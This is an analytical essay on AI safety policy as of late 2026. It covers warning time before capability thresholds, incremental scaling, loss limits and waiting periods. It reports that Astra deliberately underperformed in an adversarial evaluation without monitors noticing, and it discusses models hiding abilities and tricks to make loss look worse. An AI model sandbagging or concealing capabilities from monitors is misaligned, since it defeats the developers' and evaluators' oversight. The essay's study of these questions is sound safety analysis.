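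Critics of the rewrite have focused on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says it abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

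Fixed numbers made some of that self-assessment easier to check. Because Anthropic had committed to a date, it could report in 2024 that its tests were three days late. If a developer promises only to test regularly, or when a model seems significantly more capable, outsiders have no comparable way to tell that a test is overdue.

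## How much notice was there when capability thresholds were reached?

Outsiders can use a developer's dated public statements to measure how far ahead it saw a threshold coming. The notice period runs from the developer's warning that a level of ability was near to the day it began treating a model as having reached that level. Both dates are available for three cases between May 2025 and September 2026: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. A fourth, Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to date but may have been the biggest surprise.

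### Claude Opus 4 and help with weapons

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter set in its policy, but acknowledged that near-future models might. About three months later, on 22 May, it announced that Claude Opus 4 would have those safeguards (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The danger was that a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

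Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give such help. It explained that its policy required the stricter safeguards unless it could determine that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it had not yet determined this for Opus 4. It might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model covered by the same system card, stayed at the lower safeguard level.

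Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started work on the safeguards before any of its models needed them. Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. It was preliminary at launch, and Anthropic expected to tighten it over time.

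The three months' notice was about some future model, and the public had almost no notice about Opus 4 itself. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the news came out when *TIME* published an article before Anthropic had announced the model, then temporarily took the article down.

### ChatGPT agent and biology

OpenAI's warning about biology was more explicit. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High level, at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's o3 was still below that level. On 17 July, 29 days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High.

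The 29 days are a minimum, because OpenAI had been tracking its models' abilities for two years and publishing the results in system cards. A careful reader of those might have seen the threshold coming sooner. The company had also built biology tests that run during training, which let it measure a model's abilities regularly before release.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and chose the High classification as a precaution. Some tests were also harder to interpret because the agent could browse the web, and a model can score well by finding answers online without being able to solve the problems itself.

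ChatGPT agent is in the same model family as o3. It combines the features of two earlier products, one for long research tasks and one for operating a web browser, and adds a terminal for running code and access to users' outside data. Much of the visible change from o3 was therefore in the tools and data the model could use.

Outside commentators disagreed about how OpenAI handled this. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the company for acting without definitive evidence. A critic on LessWrong objects in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put in place the security controls that its High level requires. The critic adds that the security standard is too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

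### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Claude Mythos Preview had a limited release in April 2026, which is the firmest date available for the model. Epoch AI estimates that it was then about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber abilities, so someone extrapolating that trend would have expected a model this good at hacking in about November. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a seven-month error is equivalent to a factor of 3.6 in effective compute. Anthropic had better information than outsiders because it could test earlier checkpoints.

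General warnings had existed for years, but they did not identify which ability governments should prepare for, or when. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that his company and others strongly suspected that AI would reshape policy within a few years, but did not know exactly what form the risks would take, which made it hard to persuade legislators and to design good laws. Mythos then "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and Amodei worries that the first policy responses are at least a year behind the technology.

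### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

Astra is the only one of the four whose developer later concluded that it had met a defined threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

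Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, ruled out Critical capability for Sol. In tests lasting several days, Sol had found flaws in hardened software and turned some into the building blocks of an attack, but it never completed a working attack of critical severity. OpenAI attributed the failure mainly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them. When OpenAI announced the model, it said it was phasing the release because of a step change in the model's capabilities and the limits of benchmarks.

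Four weeks after that system card, OpenAI changed its assessment. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

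OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas about where to look. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used web browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

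In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. The difference may come from the choice of targets or how much time and computing power the testers allowed, but it leaves some doubt about how far past the threshold Astra was.

Astra improved on Sol by much more than recent progress on some tests would have predicted. In Irregular's simulations of long attacks, Sol's average success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's. Astra's was 59%, 32 points higher than Sol's. A forecast of another 3-point gain would have put Astra at about 30%.

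Other results gave more warning. In UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Sol in 7. Sol also turned one software flaw into a building block for an attack, while GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the program. These tests would have given a forecaster more reason to expect Sol's successor to complete an attack.

### The August pause

OpenAI first responded on 7 August by stopping internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards and the models' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because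 of its cyber abilities.

The threshold warning was only part of the reason for the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also links it to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. The pause covered some of Astra's training as well as other work. OpenAI held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the big run on 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold as of 1 September.

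OpenAI used some of the time to build protections that its research systems had lacked. It separated risky work from the internet more thoroughly, so that a model could not get online through a single break-in. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work OpenAI considered most dangerous, but now covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

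On 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of research jobs were still paused because OpenAI had not yet moved them to systems that met the new requirements.

### The length of the notice

| Model | Threshold | First warning used | Treated as reached | Notice | Main signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, weapons | February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | About 3 months | Pace of progress, then tests before release |
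| ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | At least 29 days | Tests during training and before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No dated crossing | – | Limited release in April 2026 | Unknown | Cyber tests, well above trend |
| Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days, or none | Tests on an upcoming model |

How much notice Astra gave depends on when the threshold counts as reached. Anthropic and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, respectively, without proof that the models needed them. If a threshold counts as reached once a company takes such precautions, the date for Astra is 7 August, when OpenAI began treating it as a possible Critical model. OpenAI first told the public that same day, so there was no notice. It spent the next 25 days confirming the result and preparing for release.

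Counting from earlier events gives a longer notice period. OpenAI reported Sol's partial attacks 54 days before it confirmed Astra's classification, but it presented them as evidence that Sol was below the threshold. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, about seven months before the confirmation. That classification showed the direction of progress but didn't indicate when a model would reach the next level.

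These periods are short compared with the buffers that developers once planned. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's original sixfold buffer would have given almost ten months' warning. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 1.2 in 29 days.

If a developer treats a threshold as crossed out of precaution and the model turns out to lack the ability, the measured notice is shorter than the real notice. For example, if Opus 4 was still well below the weapons threshold, Anthropic had more than three months before a model truly crossed it. But the table includes only crossings that a developer recognised and announced, so it would miss any that went unnoticed.

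The companies also chose the thresholds and the tests, and decided when to publish the results. Four models from two developers are too few to show a trend in the length of notice, especially since the thresholds cover different dangers. None of these crossings was irreversible in itself, since both developers could still restrict access or add safeguards. The cases therefore cannot show how much notice there would be before a failure that left no time to respond.

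### Would knowing the compute have helped?

Developers know a run's approximate compute in advance, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited it when explaining these classifications. OpenAI relied on tests and expert assessments, while Anthropic referred to the general pace of progress in its early warning about Opus 4.

Outsiders had much less information. Astra's system card describes the training in general terms and gives no compute figure. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Even if that is right, calculating the total training compute would also require knowing the type of chip and the length of the run.

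A compute figure would probably have given false reassurance about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the High level in June, then treated ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family, as High in July. Someone watching for a large new pretraining run would have had no reason to expect the change.

A single compute figure is also limited because capabilities can improve unevenly. The step from Sol to Astra produced a large gain in hacking but little or none on several biology tests. OpenAI uses four preliminary tests to judge whether a model is approaching its Critical level for biology. On one, predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble properly, Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. On another, predicting how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, Sol scored 0.43 and the better of two Astra versions 0.45,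 against a threshold of 0.75. In contrast, Astra broke 10 of 22 isolation and security systems modelled on OpenAI's own, while Sol broke one.

Three of the four biology tests are new, and all four thresholds are preliminary and rest at least partly on expert judgement, so the remaining distance to Critical is uncertain. But the comparison with Sol doesn't depend on where the thresholds lie. Nobody could have predicted rapid progress in one field and almost none in the other from Astra's training compute alone, whatever it was.

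Compute could still have helped OpenAI decide when to prepare. If it expected Astra to be a large step, it could have secured its research systems before training the model. That work kept OpenAI's largest RL run on hold until 28 August, three weeks after the warning. To start a month or two earlier, OpenAI would have needed only enough evidence to justify better security, not a precise forecast of Astra's hacking ability.

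### Usable notice or late safeguards?

There was some earlier sign of each of the three dated crossings. Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about weapons and biology before they changed their classifications, and Sol could already carry out parts of the attacks that Astra completed. Mythos came closest to a complete surprise, at least for people outside Anthropic.

People who think gradual progress gives enough warning can cite how developers used the time. Anthropic had the main ASL-3 protections ready when it released Opus 4. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and trained the model to resist misuse. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If the main danger begins when the public gets access, a delay of a few weeks can be enough to reduce it.

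The record is much less reassuring about dangers that begin inside the company. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI found before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that level, but the safeguards were still late because the model already existed and some internal work with it did not meet the new security requirements.

A month's notice may also cover a larger change in AI ability now than it did in 2025. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

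Tests may also become less reliable. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, the company's monitors failed to detect this. The conditions were deliberately adversarial, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. But the warnings about all four models depended heavily on tests, and tests could fail to give warning if a model hid its abilities.

OpenAI has started preparing earlier for the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four preliminary tests, but OpenAI is already developing four detailed scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model to create a new pathogen. It has also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to plan tests and safeguards.

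## Would deliberately smaller steps help, and at what cost?

Developers can take smaller steps than their chips allow. Incremental scaling limits each new model to a fixed multiple of the last model's compute and requires the developer to study each model before training the next. Under a 3.2-fold cap, a developer at 1 unit of compute has to train and study a model at about 3 units before training one at 10. In the earlier example, this intermediate step cut the chance of crossing the threshold from 38% to 10%, but only because models close to the threshold showed warning signs that tests could usually detect.

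### What the extra models cost

The intermediate models are smaller than the final one, so they are cheaper too. If each model uses *r* times the compute of the one before, the last intermediate model uses 1/*r* of the final run's compute, the one before it 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The extra compute *S* for *n* intermediate models, as a share of the final run, is:

$$S = \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{r^n} = \frac{1 - r^{-n}}{r - 1} < \frac{1}{r - 1}$$

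Training one extra model at 3.2 units adds 32% to the compute of a 10-unit run. If each step can be at most a doubling, halving repeatedly from 10 takes the least extra compute. It gives models at 5, 2.5 and 1.25 units and adds 88%. Training at 2, 4 and 8 units would add 140%, because the 8-unit model takes nearly as much compute as the final one.

The table applies this to the earlier 90-day, $500 million run, with 30 days to study each extra model. It assumes the developer already has all the chips for the final run and uses them for every model.

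| Largest step allowed | Extra models | Extra compute | Extra cost | Extra training time | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 1 | 32% | $160 million | 28 days | 58 days |
| 2-fold | 3 | 88% | $440 million | 79 days | 169 days |
| 1.5-fold | 5 | 174% | $870 million | 156 days | 306 days |

The delay could be shorter in practice. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer could train the 3-unit model after nine months, using the chips it has by then, and still reach 10 units after seventeen months, the same as without the intermediate model. It could also recover some of the cost by selling the intermediate model. A developer would face the full delay if it already had far more chips than its last model used, as OpenAI may have had in early 2026.

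Stopping partway through the large run to finish a copy of the model takes less time than training a separate model. The 90-day run reaches 3.2 units on day 28. Cooling down a copy takes about a day and a half, and if RL uses as much compute as pretraining, RL on the copy takes another 30 days. A separate model would need 57 days, because the developer would have to repeat the pretraining. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's much lower ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, the copy would need less than three days and the separate model about 30.

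A cap on the size of each step does not limit the speed of progress. Under a twofold cap, a developer could still double its training compute every three months, which would be a 16-fold increase in a year, far above the current trend. If it also had to wait six months between models, its compute could grow only fourfold a year. The cap would also have to apply to effective compute, not only raw compute.

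### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals from November and December 2026 do not set a maximum factor. Pachocki had written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's November post on loss, which proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He hopes the first limit will lead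 to a series of them.

Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, going from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.70–0.68, the range that OpenAI expects to be transformative, takes 5 to 9 times the effective compute. A first limit at 0.70 would therefore allow a fivefold step from a model at 0.76. To keep each step to 3.2-fold, the first two limits would have to be at about 0.72 and 0.68. These conversions are rough, since with an exponent of 0.07 reaching the same range would take only 3 to 5 times the effective compute.

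Developers would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a company's tokenizer split the same text into 10% more tokens than OpenAI's, a model equivalent to an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 would have a loss of 0.69 and seem to be in the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this effect. Defenders of the proposal replied that this adjustment is easy and that Pachocki had not yet suggested a specific rule.

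Kaplan, answering for Anthropic on 4 December, welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the details.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect the capability that RL adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137, compared with 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

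Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter "z". Its measured perplexity would be infinite, because it gives some of the real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to train a model to reserve 5% of its probability for a meaningless token, which anyone using the model could block. This would raise its log-perplexity by 0.05, so a model at 0.70 would appear to be at 0.75. With an exponent of 0.05, that increase would hide a fourfold step in effective compute.

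Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training a copy of the model to recover hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch flagrant cheating, but are less sure about changes that might have an innocent purpose, such as a new tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives.

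The third drawback is that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers will put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains on thousands of RL environments (tasks and scoring systems) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that labs could use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

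Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but loss is easier to forecast, which makes it better suited to preventing too large a step. The three measures would be more useful for deciding what a developer may do with a model it has already trained. Kaplan suggests combining them with a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a few days earlier.

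### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development but wants to slow it down. He outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. The limit is a waiting period, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

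Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Neither measure limits how much larger the next model may be. During a waiting period, Anthropic could plan and train the next model with help from the previous one. During the six-week delay, its research continues and it may get more chips. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the delayed run could be about 1.3 times as large as it would have been in November.

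| Measure | Effect on the size of a step | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental scaling | Caps it at a fixed factor | Adds a study period after each model |
| Pachocki's common limits | Stops pretraining progress at a fixed loss | No set time, since developers must reach a milestone first |
| Kaplan's extra measures | None until someone sets limits on them | Could help to decide how long a wait lasts |
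| Amodei's waiting period | None | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with research |
| Anthropic's waiting period | None | 14 days before a new model helps with research |
| Anthropic's delayed run | None | One delay of at least six weeks |

A wait does give testers more time with the newest model while the developer's use of it is restricted. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait explicitly for testing. Before testing a checkpoint, the developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of its exact weights. For a minimum period, initially 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety tests. The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so developers would have to measure each step from a model that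 testers had already studied.

Under annawang's proposal, the developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. A wait that also blocked further training would limit the size of the step too, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Better training methods would also accumulate, unused, during the wait.

### When a limit makes the next step larger

This accumulation of unused methods or compute is an overhang. If developers stayed at one level of loss for a year while their research and chip purchases continued as usual, they could then train a model with nine times the effective compute of the last one. If the limit were then lifted, the next step could be almost as large as the tenfold step that originally worried people.

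An overhang can also shorten the time between intermediate models. At ninefold annual growth, developers would normally reach 3 times the starting level after six months and 9 times after twelve. If a limit holds them at the starting level for a year and they then catch up with the old trend over three months, they reach those levels after about 13 and 14.5 months. Both models arrive later, but the gap between them shrinks from six months to about five weeks. Researchers would have less time to study the first model before anyone built the second.

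Larsen and colleagues consider overhang a significant weakness of a loss limit, particularly because someone could leak or steal the unused methods. They expect a loss limit to create less overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because developers could keep improving their models through post-training. The gap that Kaplan criticises therefore has an advantage, since it would let developers use some of their progress as they made it.

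Other ways of slowing down have the same problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research and training aimed at better capabilities to 15% of a company's compute. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% for this work before any limit, so it could increase its capabilities compute 4.3-fold once the cap ended. A waiting period leaves an overhang of capable models that the company has not yet used for research.

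Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. Developers might also keep the limit or lift it gradually, for example through incremental scaling. A ninefold overhang, built up over a year, would take two steps under a 3.2-fold cap or four under a twofold cap, with time to study each model. This works only if developers still accept a cap when they know they could train a much larger model immediately.

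### How much time a wait buys

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much Amodei's proposal would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They calculated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute increases 1.4-fold in 60 days.

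Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results for a 60- to 90-day wait. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

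The two analyses use versions of the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one of the model's main assumptions, so that AI improves much more slowly at judging whether good experimental results will be useful in practice. AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all such work then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027, even without any slowdown. This twenty-month difference is about five times the delay from a 60-day wait, so the estimates of 126 and 37 days could be far off. The main reason for the small effect would remain, though, as long as researchers could use a nearly equivalent older model.

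Amodei has a more ambitious aim, writing in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by about a year if it began in January 2027, though they say they are not very confident in the details. Their estimate is at least plausible, because a cut from 64% to 15% equals about eleven months of growth in training compute at the current trend.

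But the date of superintelligence doesn't fully measure the effect of a waiting period. Sixty days is about four times as long as the two-week test in the earlier 90-day run, and testers could use the extra time to bring out more of what a model can do. If they find something alarming, the developer may stop for much longer than 60 days. The 126-day figure only measures how much the wait slows research if nobody acts on the test results.

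### Rivals who keep going

A developer that takes smaller steps may fall behind one that does not. Suppose the first developer is six months ahead of the second and has the chips for a tenfold step. According to the cost table, training one extra model would use up about two months of its lead. Training three would use up five and a half months, leaving less than two weeks. Capping steps at 1.5-fold would put the competitor well ahead.

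Amodei accepts that most of the plan depends on coordination. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but notes that some forms of cooperation are legally difficult without government support. He also wants governments to seek agreements with countries such as China. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

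Lifland thinks the American lead is much too short. He and his colleagues expect that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, which will probably require an international agreement. They recommend pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations fail, they would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

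Any agreement would need a way to check compliance. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record what they use their chips for and publish the totals after an independent audit. Auditors could use the same records to check whether a company had trained a model larger than a cap allowed. Effective compute would be harder to check, because auditors would also have to judge how good the company's methods were.

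Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it unconditionally, without waiting for rivals, and he criticises Anthropic for not adopting the longer wait alone. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that nobody could stop, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. This assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but in Gould and Bostock's model, where research continues, the gain is 37 days.

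### Driving in fog

Häggström objects more broadly that slowing down cannot help people who do not know where the danger begins. He imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see a hand in front of them. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He says the driver has to stop the car in either case.

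Whether slowing down helps depends on how far the driver can see. With a one-second reaction time and good brakes, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and 28 metres from 50 km/h. If the driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing from 90 to 50 km/h lets the car stop before the edge, but slowing to 85 doesn't, because the car still needs 63 metres. If the driver can see only half a metre, none of these speeds is safe.

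For AI, the distance the driver can see corresponds to how far below a threshold the warning signs begin. If they appear in models within a factor *v* of the threshold, a developer whose steps are no larger than *v* will always have at least one model in that range to test. Steps of size *v* require extra compute of less than 1/(*v* − 1) of the final run. This limit is 46% for a factor of 3.2, 100% for a factor of 2, and 500% for a factor of 1.2. As *v* approaches 1, the limit grows without bound and the largest safe step shrinks to nothing. Häggström's advice to stop is therefore correct if there is no visible warning.

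Tests can still miss the signs. With the 80% chance of detection assumed earlier, one model in the visible range leaves a 20% chance of missing the danger. Steps of 1.8-fold would put two models in a 3.2-fold range and reduce that chance to 4%, if the errors were independent. The errors might not be independent, because both models would probably take the same tests, and a flaw in those tests could hide the danger both times.

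Some evidence suggests that the danger threshold is easier to anticipate for certain capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out parts of the attacks that Astra later completed, so a developer watching for partial success had a warning sign one model earlier. The prospects are worse for deception, where uncertainty about the threshold may grow as models approach it. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects current alignment audits to become less reliable as loss falls, while models become more aware that someone is testing them.

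Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This supports Häggström's claim that nobody knows where the threshold for danger is. Small steps could still help without that knowledge, as long as tests reveal the danger when a model is close to it.

Stopping also gives developers time to learn from existing models, which Amodei calls an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He says models in 2023 were too weak for people to learn much about alignment from a slowdown. The fact that researchers still have so much to learn from current models supports his slower pace, but it also weakens the case for moving forward at all in the meantime.

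Stopping leaves the problem of deciding when to start again. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that people are unlikely to find a way soon. He also argues that pacing should restrict AI research as well as training runs. Otherwise, better methods would keep lowering the compute threshold towards the level where training had stopped.
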